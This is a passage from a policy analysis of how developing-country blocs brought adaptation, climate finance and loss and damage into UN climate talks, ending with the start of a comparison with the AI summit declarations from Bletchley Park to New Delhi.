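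In the first period, up to 2000, the G77 paid little attention to adaptation. The four statements the study lists from these years mention it twice in total, as often as they mention mitigation. Adaptation received more attention in the second period, from 2001 to 2015, and "fully blossomed" in the third, from 2016 to 2023. This fits Lesolle's complaint that the G77 made adaptation a priority only late.

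The study attributes the group's influence mainly to two kinds of power. One is naming and shaming, in which a bloc publicly identifies states that break a promise or refuse to negotiate, which somewhat damages their reputation. The G77's press conference in Paris on 3 December 2015 looks like an example. The other is using scientific knowledge to support its demands. The G77 seems to have adopted this tactic later, since the four early statements do not cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. Ruiz-Campillo and Bueno Rubial conclude that the group established adaptation as a core pillar of climate action.

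Their approach is close to what political scientists call process tracing. A researcher sets out the steps by which a cause is supposed to have produced an outcome, then looks for the evidence each step should have left. If the G77 won the global goal, for instance, its members should have proposed something like it before other parties accepted it, and there should be signs that others resisted. The evidence for the global goal is quite good. The African Group first formulated it, developing countries pushed for it, and the treaty includes a version of it.

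The method is weaker at showing what would have happened without the bloc. The adaptation text improved after the press conference in Paris, but ministers and the French presidency were also bargaining during those nine days, and private concessions rarely leave a public record. Official statements are especially hard to rely on because governments write them partly to look influential. It would help to interview European and American negotiators about why they gave way, and to compare this case with demands that the G77's members pressed just as hard but failed to win.

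Adaptation was most prominent within the G77 after 2016, but parties took the decisions at Marrakesh, Bali, Cancún and Paris before then. Those decisions may therefore also have influenced how much attention the G77 gave to adaptation. Once the Paris Agreement contained a global goal and a regular review, the G77 had far more to make statements about.

### Other explanations for adaptation's rise

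IPCC findings, visible climate impacts, slow progress on mitigation, and donors' own interests are other plausible explanations. Each helps explain why governments paid more attention to adaptation, but they explain less well why it got a separate pillar, a goal drafted in Africa, and a fund whose board has a developing-country majority.

The effect of the IPCC's findings is the hardest to separate from that of the blocs' efforts. Singh and Bose, who had reason to credit developing countries, wrote that the panel's 2001 report caused the shift towards adaptation institutions that year. They also named its 2007 report as one reason for the change at Bali. The dates are consistent with this account, but Singh and Bose also complained that "report after report" had made the urgency clear while most of the effort went into debate. New findings seem to have mattered most when somebody was ready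 to use them in the negotiations, which was the second of the G77's two tactics. Climate science also cannot determine who should pay for a sea wall or who should sit on the board of the fund that pays for it.

Visible climate damage probably explains more of the recent attention to adaptation than of the early attention. *The global goal on adaptation must respond to actual needs*, written by two climate diplomacy specialists for Dialogue Earth, opens with the fact that 2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. National governments have also been acting at home, and 46% of the laws and policies covered by *Climate change adaptation laws and policies* (2026) date from 2020 or later. But the main adaptation institutions were created before then. Small island states were already raising the adverse effects of climate change in 1991, long before most governments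 saw adaptation as urgent for themselves.

If governments had cut emissions quickly, there would be much less to adapt to. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the failed Antalya pact, put expected warming at around 2.6°C even if countries fully implement their national plans. That is down from more than 4°C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement, but it still implies a great deal of damage. Slow mitigation makes adaptation necessary everywhere, but each country could have built its own defences without international negotiation. Developing countries made adaptation a subject for the talks with their fairness argument about who had caused the problem.

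Donors had their own reasons to give way, as they wanted a treaty that, unlike the Kyoto targets, applied to all countries. Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko of South Africa, who chaired the G77 in Paris, said that developing countries had agreed in 2011 to negotiate such a treaty in return for developed countries honouring their existing commitments and accepting a second round of Kyoto targets. In Paris the Like-Minded group warned that it would not allow an "early harvesting of matters", meaning that others could not settle the subjects they cared about, such as mitigation, and leave the rest for later.

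This is issue linkage. The blocs' own leverage was part of what moved donors, so donors' interests are less of a rival explanation than they first appear. Linkage also fits the pattern of the concessions, since donors could get a treaty signed by conceding little more than wording and committees. If donors had wanted adaptation on the agenda for its own sake, they would have had little reason to bracket "support" nine days before the end.

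The convention itself may be part of the reason adaptation became a main subject. Coventry's thesis on climate finance examined how rules from the convention's original design affected countries' power in later disputes, up to 2015. Those rules could have had a similar effect on adaptation. Developing countries were weak in 1992, but because they had secured Article 4.4, they could spend the next three decades asking developed countries to keep a promise rather than grant a favour.

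## What was promised and paid in climate finance and loss and damage

In Article 4.3 of the 1992 convention, developed countries also made a broader promise to provide "new and additional financial resources" to help developing countries carry out the treaty. The article doesn't specify a total, each donor's share, or what the money must be additional to, and governments have argued about all three ever since.

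Their claims are easier to check if readers distinguish between a place on the agenda, a pledge, money paid in and money received. A pledge is an amount a government says it will give. Money counts as paid in once the donor transfers it to a fund, usually after signing a contribution agreement. It reaches the recipient only after the fund approves a project and releases the cash, which can take years more.

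### The $100 billion goal

Developed countries made their best-known pledge, $100 billion a year by 2020, at the Copenhagen conference. They tied it to "meaningful" mitigation by developing countries, and the accord allowed for both public and private money. It did not divide the sum among donors, so nobody could show that any one government had broken the promise.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tracked the $100 billion goal since 2015 at the donors' request. It counted $83.3 billion for 2020 and $89.6 billion for 2021. Developed countries first met the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Donors had only committed some of this money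 in those years, and it may reach recipients much later.

Nearly two thirds of the 2024 total went to mitigation. Adaptation received a quarter, down from a third in 2020. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reported that low-income countries got only 7%. That was $9.6 billion, down from $11.1 billion in 2022. The poorest countries' needs had given the fairness argument much of its force, but middle-income countries have more emissions to cut and are easier to lend to.

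### Two funds and their sources of money

Most climate funds depend on donations, but negotiators gave the Adaptation Fund its own income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned carbon credits, which companies and governments in rich countries could buy. The fund received 2% of the credits from most projects and sold them. A project that earned 100,000 credits gave the fund 2,000, which would bring in $30,000 at $15 a credit but only $1,000 at 50 cents.

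Credits that had sold for well over $10 were worth less than a dollar by 2013, and the levy has raised only about $200 million. The fund now relies on donors, and it missed its $300 million annual fundraising target in both 2023 and 2024, according to NRDC's *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*. The Paris Agreement's new carbon market has a 5% levy for adaptation, but the money it raises will also depend on how many credits people buy and at what price.

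The Green Climate Fund has no levy, though its 2011 founding document states that it will receive money from developed countries. Its first fundraising round brought in about $10 billion in pledges in 2014. The United States pledged $3 billion of this and had paid $2 billion by 2023, when it promised another $3 billion. In 2025 it cancelled the $4 billion it had not yet paid, and the fund had no way to compel payment.

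The Green Climate Fund has still become a large source of finance. Its board approved more than USD 3 billion for projects in a second consecutive record year, but the cash follows later (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026). During COP31, the Green Climate Fund (2026) announced that the first pledge to its next fundraising round came from Solomon Islands, one of the small, poor states the fund is meant to help.

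### The Baku goal

Developing countries asked for a new goal of $1.3 trillion a year at the 2024 conference in Baku. The final decision only calls on "all actors" to raise that much from all sources by 2035. The goal itself is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", which is only $50 billion more than the previous draft offered. Delegates from the least developed countries and small island states walked out of a meeting on the last Saturday. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the decision "little more than an optical illusion" after the president had declared it adopted.

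Developing countries had got a finance figure into the decision, but nobody had accepted a duty to pay it. The LDCs had also asked for at least $220 billion a year for themselves, and the small islands for $39 billion. The decision guarantees neither amount. Climate Funds Update (2026) points out that it also has no separate target for adaptation or for loss and damage.

Climate finance would have to grow by about 7.4% a year to get from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035. It grew by 2.9% from 2023 to 2024. Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026), a response from a coalition of campaign groups, called the current level "very far" from the new goal. That's fair, but comparing the two totals somewhat exaggerates the effort required, because some of the increase may come from new counting rules. Governments can now count all climate finance from the multilateral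 development banks, such as the World Bank, whereas the OECD counted only the share attributable to developed countries. Developing countries' voluntary contributions can count too. The first official progress report is due in 2028.

### Adaptation money after Belém

At Glasgow in 2021, developed countries accepted a target of doubling their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion. They provided and mobilised $34.7 billion in 2024, which left $5.8 billion to add in 2025. The UN Environment Programme had already concluded in *Developing countries will need US$310 billion annually for climate change adaptation* (2025) that they would miss the target on current trends. OECD figures for 2025 will not be available before 2027.

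The LDCs had wanted the Belém call for tripling adaptation finance to set a deadline of 2030, not 2035. With no agreed baseline, tripling could mean quite different amounts. Three times the Glasgow target is $120 billion a year, the figure that COP31 left undecided. UNEP's latest report starts from a lower level. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reported UNEP's finding that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, and that tripling would cover at most 29% of this. That is about $88 billion, so the choice of baseline could change the total by more than $30 billion a year.

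Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public adaptation finance in 2024, according to allAfrica's (2026) report on the same UNEP study. International public flows grew by only $1 billion in a year. UNEP's figure is lower than the OECD's mainly because it leaves out private money.

Finance between developing countries is growing faster, from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026). This makes the old division between donors and recipients less exact, but the amount is still far too small to fill the gap.

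### Loss and damage, from an insurance pool to a fund

The demand for loss and damage funding is older than the convention. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the small island states, proposed an international insurance pool to compensate islands for harm from rising seas. Industrialised countries would have paid into it under a formula based on their national income and carbon dioxide emissions. The convention kept only a mention of insurance among the measures that parties should consider.

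The 2013 conference in Warsaw opened three days after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines. Juan Hoffmaister led the G77's negotiators out of a late-night session on loss and damage. Parties then created the Warsaw International Mechanism, which gathers knowledge about loss and damage and coordinates work on it, but has no fund.

Loss and damage got its own article in the Paris Agreement two years later, but parties specified in the accompanying decision that the article gave no basis for liability or compensation. In 2019 parties added the Santiago Network to arrange technical assistance. The first country it helped was Vanuatu, in 2025. At Glasgow in 2021 the G77 asked for a finance facility and got a series of dialogues instead.

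Pakistan chaired the G77 in 2022. That summer, floods there affected 33 million people and displaced eight million. On behalf of the group, Pakistan proposed an agenda item on funding arrangements for loss and damage, and parties accepted it at Sharm el-Sheikh in November after overnight talks. Finance for loss and damage had never had its own agenda item at a COP before. Developed countries agreed on the understanding that discussions under the item would not cover liability or compensation.

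That understanding gave parties until 2024 to reach a decision, but the G77 insisted on a fund at once. Late in the second week, the EU offered to accept one if it served only the most vulnerable countries, drew on more donors and came with stronger action on emissions. The offer could have split the group, since LDCs and small islands were sure to qualify while many other members were not. But the G77 held together, and the final decision established a fund to help "developing countries that are particularly vulnerable" without listing which countries those were.

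Pakistan's position probably helped, because its ministers could speak both for the bloc and for a country that had just suffered a disaster. But the floods would have put pressure on donors whichever country chaired the bloc, and the island states had been making the case for three decades. It's difficult to separate these causes from a single example.

A committee spent 2023 designing the fund. Developing countries proposed text saying it should be able to spend at least $100 billion a year. Developed countries replied that the fund's size was outside the committee's mandate, and the figure was dropped. Developed countries also wanted the World Bank to host the fund, while developing countries feared that this would weaken its accountability to the climate talks. As a compromise, the bank would host it for four years on certain conditions. Developing countries got 14 of the 26 board seats,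 but all contributions are voluntary. Climate Funds Update called the language on contributions "a clear retreat" from the Green Climate Fund's founding document.

### What the loss and damage fund has received and spent

Parties adopted the design of the loss and damage fund on the first day of the Dubai conference in 2023, and pledges of about $661 million followed. Donors added roughly $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. By February 2026, Climate Funds Update put total pledges at $817 million. Donors had signed agreements for $591 million of that and paid $445 million. The United Arab Emirates had pledged $100 million and paid $15 million. Italy had made one of the largest pledges but had not yet signed an agreement. The United States had pledged only $17.5 million but had paid it in full.

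The gap between pledges and payments limits what the loss and damage fund can plan. Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* reported that in July 2025 the fund's board members from developing countries complained that only $348 million was available. The board set aside $250 million for its first round of projects, with a limit of $20 million for each. Developing countries submitted 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion. By September 2026 pledges had reached $822 million, but the fund had paid out nothing, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026).

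The loss and damage fund faced its first real test in Nepal, where floods on 26 August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. A week later, board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific and the LDCs asked for an emergency meeting, according to Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test*. Nepal requested $20 million, the maximum allowed. Its climate negotiator Raju Pandit Chhetri told Carbon Brief that the money was for "rapid response" and would be "a peanut" if it had to pay for reconstruction.

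The board met on 22 October and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, its first funding decision. Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, reported that $1.6 million of this was for administration and that Nepal still had to submit a detailed proposal for the board to approve. Some board members reportedly worried about setting a precedent. Nepal's government put the cost of recovery and reconstruction at $4.7 billion, according to ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026), so the remaining $20 million would cover about 0.4%. The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal’s recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the country was taking out more loans to rebuild.

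At COP31 the following month, the Arab Group and the Philippines wanted parties to tell the fund to develop a procedure for rapid payments. The LDCs wanted parties to call on developed countries for new, grant-based contributions. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) described how both proposals were dropped from the text. The EU said that singling out rapid payments amounted to "micro-managing" the board, and New Zealand thought more guidance was premature before the fund had approved its first requests. A late draft still recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, but the final decision left that out too. The board was due to consider more requests in December.

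### Promise, delivery and need

The table shows the latest OECD and UNEP figures alongside those for the loss and damage fund. The figure for loss and damage needs comes from research that Climate Funds Update cites.

| Subject | Promise | Delivery | Estimated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $100 billion a year by 2020, then at least $300 billion a year by 2035 | $136.7 billion in 2024 | $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, the sum developing countries demanded |
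| Adaptation | About $40 billion in 2025, then triple by 2035 from an undecided baseline | $34.7 billion in 2024 | About $305 billion a year by 2035 |
| Loss and damage fund | $822 million in total pledges, with no agreed target | $445 million paid in by February 2026, and nothing paid out by 22 October | About $400 billion a year for all loss and damage |

Estimates of need are much less certain than the other figures, because they depend on future warming and on which costs the researchers include. The last row also compares one fund with the total need, although insurance, aid and national budgets pay for some of the recovery. Some campaigners still want the fund to cover nearly all of it. More than 200 organisations asked its board to aim for $50 billion a year from 2027 and at least $400 billion by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*.

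### What should count as climate finance

The OECD adds up four kinds of money: finance that governments give or lend directly, the developed countries' share of finance from multilateral bodies, export credits, and private investment that public money helped attract. Critics object to how it treats loans, private money and existing aid.

Loans make up most public climate finance, and the OECD counts them at face value. If a country takes a $100 million interest-free loan and repays it all after ten years, the repayment is worth about $61 million today, discounted at 5% a year. The lender has in effect given away $39 million. If the loan carries 5% interest, the lender has given away nothing. Either loan adds $100 million to the OECD's total. In 2024 the charity Oxfam tried to correct for this, and for projects that were only partly about climate. It estimated that the 2022 total was worth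 between $28 billion and $35 billion.

Private finance rose by $7.6 billion in 2024 to $30.5 billion, while the total rose by only $3.9 billion, so all other finance must have fallen by about $3.7 billion. In *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, Eurodad asked who controls private finance and how much of it reaches the people who need it most. Investors want a return, which they can get from a solar farm but usually not from a sea wall.

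Relabelled aid is harder to measure. If a donor moves $10 million from schools to flood defences, its climate finance rises by $10 million and its total aid doesn't change. The convention promised "new and additional" money, but without an agreed starting point nobody can prove that such a transfer breaks the promise. Campaigners quoted in Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* suspected that donors were doing this more as their aid budgets shrank.

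Estimates of climate finance can differ widely. In 2015 the OECD put the previous year's total at $62 billion. India's finance ministry answered that the only hard number available was $2.2 billion, the amount that special climate funds had disbursed. The two figures covered different kinds of money, counted at different stages.

The OECD's method is defensible. Counting private finance is consistent with the Copenhagen promise, which was to "mobilise" money and explicitly included private sources. A cheap loan can also be the right way to pay for a power plant that will earn enough to repay it. The case for grants is much stronger for adaptation in poor countries, and strongest for loss and damage, where there may be nothing left to earn an income from.

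### Why the money fell behind the agenda

Success on the agenda did not secure the money, mainly because donors could agree to a new agenda item, or even a new fund, and decide later how much to pay. Developing countries could use the consensus rule to get finance into the text, but they have no vote in the parliaments that approve donors' budgets.

The $100 billion goal probably still helped to increase climate finance. By the OECD's count, climate finance rose from about $52 billion in 2013 to $136.7 billion in 2024, and 15 years of complaints about the goal probably contributed. The goal had an amount, a deadline and an organisation counting the money, whereas the loss and damage fund has no target, and new pledges to it slowed after its first conference. But the $100 billion goal also had the loosest definition of what counted, which made it easier to meet. Agreed shares for each donor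 might have worked better, as they did for the ozone treaty's fund.

The G77 also lost leverage by securing the fund before agreeing on its size. At Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, it left the amount to a committee that met the next year. By then the rest of the COP27 package was already in place, so the group had less to withhold when developed countries refused the $100 billion. Holding out for an amount in 2022 might have won the group more money or lost it the fund.

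## Whether adaptation and finance displaced emission cuts

Global emissions kept rising during the three decades in which developing countries brought adaptation and finance into the climate talks. One possible explanation is that the new subjects took effort away from mitigation. This displacement argument has three premises:

1. Negotiating time and money are limited.
2. The blocs moved some of both towards adaptation and finance.
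3. Without that move, the time and money would have gone to mitigation and produced larger emission cuts.

The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns something that didn't happen, and it can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose adaptation takes up 30 of every 100 negotiating hours, but half the delegations would have left if it had not been on the agenda. Negotiators might then achieve more on mitigation in the remaining 70 hours than they would have in 100 hours without those delegations.

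### Adaptation as a surrender

An older version of the argument was that people who expected to cope with climate change would see less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, as when an insured driver takes less care. Many environmentalists feared this effect in the 1990s and so avoided the subject of adaptation. Al Gore, then a US senator, described adaptation in 1992 as a "kind of laziness".

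*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) gave three reasons why this attitude could not last. Emission cuts take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, so some warming was already unavoidable. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as population growth on coasts. And developing countries were asking for more attention to adaptation, as they had in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

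They also argued that mitigation had displaced adaptation. The convention treats adaptation only as a response to human-caused climate change, which makes it look like a cost of failed mitigation. Pielke (2005) had already argued in *Misdefining "climate change"* that defining climate change this way biases policy against adaptation. One of the 2007 article's examples was the Philippines, where policymakers had begun to worry about seas rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year. Meanwhile, groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more.

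The example shows that a focus on emissions can hide other causes of flooding, but not that adaptation takes nothing away from mitigation. Pielke and colleagues accepted that political attention is limited, and if mitigation could crowd out adaptation in the 1990s, adaptation could later crowd out mitigation. Al Gore stopped worrying about this. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him telling The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention."

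### Experiments on public support

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested the moral hazard version directly with two experiments. In the first, each participant read a news article that presented an irrigation technology in one of three ways: as a means to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other versions and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither gave any sign that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation.

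*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) reports an experiment in which 2,000 people in the United States read an invented article about a proposed petrol tax. The control group read that a failure to cut emissions could be catastrophic, while other groups read about the possible costs of adapting. Information on costs slightly raised support for the tax, and more specific details raised it further. This is only a partial test of moral hazard, since reading that adaptation is expensive gives people a reason to prefer prevention. An article about how well sea walls work might have had a different effect.

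Surveys also suggest that mitigation and adaptation policies appeal to the same people. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, found a strong association between support for the two in European samples of 616 and 309 people. Bouman, Emmerling and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies*, found support for both among 27,910 respondents in nine European countries.

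Results differ when people have to choose between mitigation and adaptation. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, asked 2,182 people in Germany to prioritise between them. People who became more aware of near-term risks to Germany shifted towards national adaptation, while those who became more aware of long-term global risks shifted towards mitigation. These results are compatible with the others, because people can support both policies in a survey and still favour one when money is short, as it usually is for finance ministers.

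There is less evidence on governments. *Does mitigation shape adaptation?* reports a positive correlation between mitigation and adaptation policies in European cities, partly because cities could build their adaptation policies on earlier mitigation work. But a city with a capable environment department might do more of both anyway. None of these studies observed how diplomats divide their time during two weeks of negotiations.

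### Negotiating time

Time at the climate talks is limited but not completely fixed. UNFCCC's *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024) reports that from 1995 to 2023, the number of provisional agenda items rose by 50% for the governing bodies, such as the COP, and by 87% for the two bodies that prepare their decisions. Some of this growth is duplication, because the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each added a governing body with its own agenda.

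The secretariat made room for more negotiations by allowing six at once instead of four. This helps large delegations more than small ones, since three negotiators can follow only three meetings at a time. The shortage of time is therefore worst for small, poor countries, including some of the islands that press hardest for emission cuts.

The agenda counts by Allan and Bhandary show how often each subject came up from 1995 to 2019.

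| Subject | Appearances on agendas |
|---|---:|
| National reporting ("transparency") | 538 |
| Mitigation | 534 |
| Finance | 266 |
| Effects of climate policies on other countries ("response measures") | 224 |
| Adaptation | 116 |
| Loss and damage | 28 |

Finance, adaptation, and loss and damage together appeared 410 times, less often than mitigation alone. Response measures, a particular concern of fossil-fuel exporters, appeared almost twice as often as adaptation. The table somewhat understates adaptation, because Allan and Bhandary counted the Adaptation Fund's 41 appearances as finance. It also counts appearances rather than discussion time, so an item that nobody discussed counts as much as one that ministers debated at length.

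The trend gives the displacement argument some support. Mitigation appeared 40 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2019, while finance and "loss and damage" appeared slightly more often. In 2016 the African Group and other developing countries also objected that the agenda for work on the Paris Agreement focused too much on mitigation, and parties had to negotiate a new one.

But Allan and Bhandary attribute the fall partly to the design of the agreement. Each country now chooses its own emissions target, so the parties have less to negotiate about emission cuts. In Glasgow in 2021, they restored some of that negotiation by creating a yearly ministerial meeting on pre-2030 emission cuts.

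Governments did not always make good use of mitigation's place on the agenda. More than a third of the recurring mitigation items were about carbon markets. Emissions from international aviation and shipping were on the agenda 38 times, more than any other mitigation item, yet there is no sign of a substantive discussion since 2005. Adaptation can hardly have displaced that discussion, because the item was already on the agenda and governments chose not to take it up.

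### Money and conditional targets

The division of climate finance supports the argument less than the agendas do. By the OECD's count, nearly two thirds of the 2024 total went to mitigation, and adaptation's share had fallen since 2020. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 November 2025* (2025), the Like-Minded group complained that a report on a finance forum concentrated on mitigation and glossed over adaptation.

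If donors had spent all their 2024 adaptation finance on mitigation instead, mitigation finance for developing countries would have been roughly 40% higher. That is the most mitigation finance that adaptation finance could have displaced. The true figure is probably much lower, because some donors would have spent the money on other aid or not at all.

Most climate finance pays for emission cuts, so finance as a whole does not compete with mitigation. Article 4.7 of the 1992 convention says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology.

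Many countries follow the same logic in their national targets, promising one cut unconditionally and a deeper one if they receive support. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32% below their projected level on its own, or about 43% below with international help. If the condition is genuine, a country that demands finance is also offering to cut emissions further.

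It's hard to tell how many of these conditions are genuine, because a government can exaggerate its projected emissions or attach conditions to a cut it plans to make anyway. Conditional targets therefore show that countries connect finance with mitigation, but not how much mitigation an extra dollar would buy.

### The island states' campaign for 1.5°C

The displacement argument is weakest for the small island states, which demanded deeper emission cuts and payment for loss and damage at the same time. At Copenhagen in 2009, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) pressed for a 1.5°C limit on warming while the largest economies were settling on 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord kept 2°C but called for a review that would consider the lower limit.

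By the Paris conference in 2015, the islands had gained powerful supporters. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had organised an informal High Ambition Coalition that came to include the EU, the United States and many developing countries. The Paris Agreement commits parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and it includes a separate article on loss and damage.

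The demands to limit warming and to pay for the damage it causes are compatible, since less warming means less damage, and somebody still has to pay for the damage that remains. Parties invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming. When the report appeared in 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to "welcome" it in the text of that year's conference.

The islands have not always secured both finance and commitments to cut emissions. At COP27 in 2022, they won the loss and damage fund, but parties did not agree on the stronger fossil-fuel language that many islands wanted. That outcome gives some support to the argument that finance displaced emission cuts.

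At COP31 in Antalya, some islands rejected a pact that included a renewed call to triple adaptation finance. *Why we stay in the room* (Michael, 2026) explains the decision from the perspective of Fiji's chief negotiator, whose own country had declared a state of disaster because of drought on 18 November, during the conference. According to the summary in *Pacific states were right to refuse a weak COP31 deal* (Solomon Times, 2026), he objected mainly because the pact did not mention fossil fuels. He argued that every COP text becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, so a weak one would have limited what COP32 could agree, while having no new text kept the 2023 call to move away from fossil fuels as the minimum.

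The islands gave up little adaptation money by refusing, because the pact had no baseline for the tripling. They were also divided over the fossil-fuel language. AOSIS finance negotiator Thibyan Ibrahim had earlier told reporters, "We're never going to say no to adaptation finance," according to Changemakr's *Call to triple adaptation finance*. Fiji's decision is still evidence that a country in urgent need of adaptation can put mitigation text first.

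### Fairness as a defence against emission cuts

Large emerging economies and oil exporters have used the fairness argument differently. Kasa and colleagues reported that at the 2006 COP in Nairobi, the G77 refused to discuss new commitments for developing countries while calling for more from industrialised ones. This position was easy to defend for a country with almost no emissions, but it also protected the emissions of China, which was already one of the world's two largest emitters.

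Kasa and colleagues called the G77's oil exporters "the unwilling" and its least developed countries "the powerless". The Like-Minded group has a similar mix. In *National interests and coalition positions*, Castro (2020) used automatic text analysis to compare the group's position papers with its members' preferences, and noted that unity in such a mixed group may have drawbacks.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* names Saudi Arabia and Russia among the states for which a fossil-fuel roadmap was a red line at Belém. Many more states were opposed or indifferent, since Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans* reported that more than 100 countries declined to support the roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation.

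Russia is a useful comparison because it is not in the G77 and does not depend on the bloc's case for adaptation or aid. Even if adaptation had never reached the agenda, Saudi Arabia would still have had oil to sell and a consensus rule it could use to block text. The fairness argument probably made exporters' resistance more respectable and helped them keep poorer allies, but it did not create their interest in blocking fossil-fuel text.

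### Would developing countries have joined the Paris Agreement without finance?

Most would probably have refused, at least in 2015. For years the G77 had rejected new duties for its members, and it attached conditions when it agreed in 2011 to negotiate a treaty for all countries. *Climate Negotiators Will Talk About Anything But Finance and Decarbonization*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, claims that the ambitions in the Paris Agreement were "always contingent" on finance. That isn't true of every country, but it describes the G77's official position well.

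Other things besides finance changed between 2006 and 2015. Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own targets, so joining committed them to much less than a Kyoto-style limit would have. Solar power had also become far cheaper. China announced in a 2014 joint statement with the United States that its emissions would peak around 2030, and it didn't make that promise in return for climate finance.

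China produces about 30% of global emissions, while the 43 least developed countries produce very little. A treaty without finance might therefore have lost a large share of its signatures but a much smaller share of its emission cuts. It would also have lost the islands' pressure for a 1.5°C goal, and the large emitters might have found it easier to promise less.

One of the separate energy deals that Kasa and colleagues discussed, the Asia-Pacific Partnership, included China and India but not the rest of the G77. The two countries formed it with the United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea in the mid-2000s to cooperate on energy technology. It required no emission cuts, even though its members were big emitters and no small island states were there to ask for sea walls. One weak partnership can't settle whether adaptation and finance displaced emission cuts, particularly as the US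 government of the time opposed binding targets, but it shows that a narrow agenda does not by itself produce mitigation.

### Which of the four outcomes fits best

Addition fits best, certainly up to the Paris Agreement. Parties gave adaptation and loss and damage their own institutions while they kept negotiating mitigation and adopted a tighter temperature goal. Absorption hardly fits, because mitigation still has its own goals and measures, and nobody has redefined emissions as a development problem.

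There are signs that emission cuts were sidelined in recent talks. In Antalya, parties adopted decisions on adaptation and finance, but Chatterjee and Kung report that they adopted none on the Mitigation Work Programme or on guidance for national climate plans. However, European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that measures on both mitigation and adaptation were lost with the pact. At the Bonn talks that June, negotiators had also failed to agree on either emission cuts or adaptation funding, according to Carbon Brief.

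Some work on mitigation is moving to other forums. After COP30 in Belém, Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate conference in April 2026 on moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief reported that during COP31 about 80 countries signed up, outside the formal negotiations, to a target of getting 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. The shift is partial, since the same governments still attend the UN talks. Its main cause seems to be the consensus rule, which lets opponents block fossil-fuel text however much time negotiators have.

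The evidence is fairly strong that adaptation did not take most of the money for mitigation. The evidence on negotiating time is weaker because the agenda counts stop in 2019, before the loss and damage fund and the latest disputes over finance. Whether a narrower treaty would have cut emissions faster is a matter of judgement, but the G77's long refusal to accept new duties and the record of the Asia-Pacific Partnership both suggest it would not have.

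## What changed in the AI summit declarations, and who changed it

The climate talks kept their goals and institutions for emission cuts after adding adaptation and finance to the agenda. The agenda of the AI summits changed faster and more completely. In November 2023, governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In February 2026, governments in New Delhi signed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

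The declarations and drafts only partly support crediting the change to developing countries, although India was the first host from the Global South, a loose name for those countries. Frontier risk had already nearly disappeared from the main text in Paris, a year before India's summit, and the United States had at least as much reason as India to want it removed.

### What the four texts contain

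*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to work on shared research and risk-based national policies. Only one sentence was about developing countries, and it welcomed policies that could help them build AI capacity.

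The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a discussion of countries that lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some participants ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical enablers of AI safety. Participants therefore raised access at the first summit in the series, partly as a safety issue.

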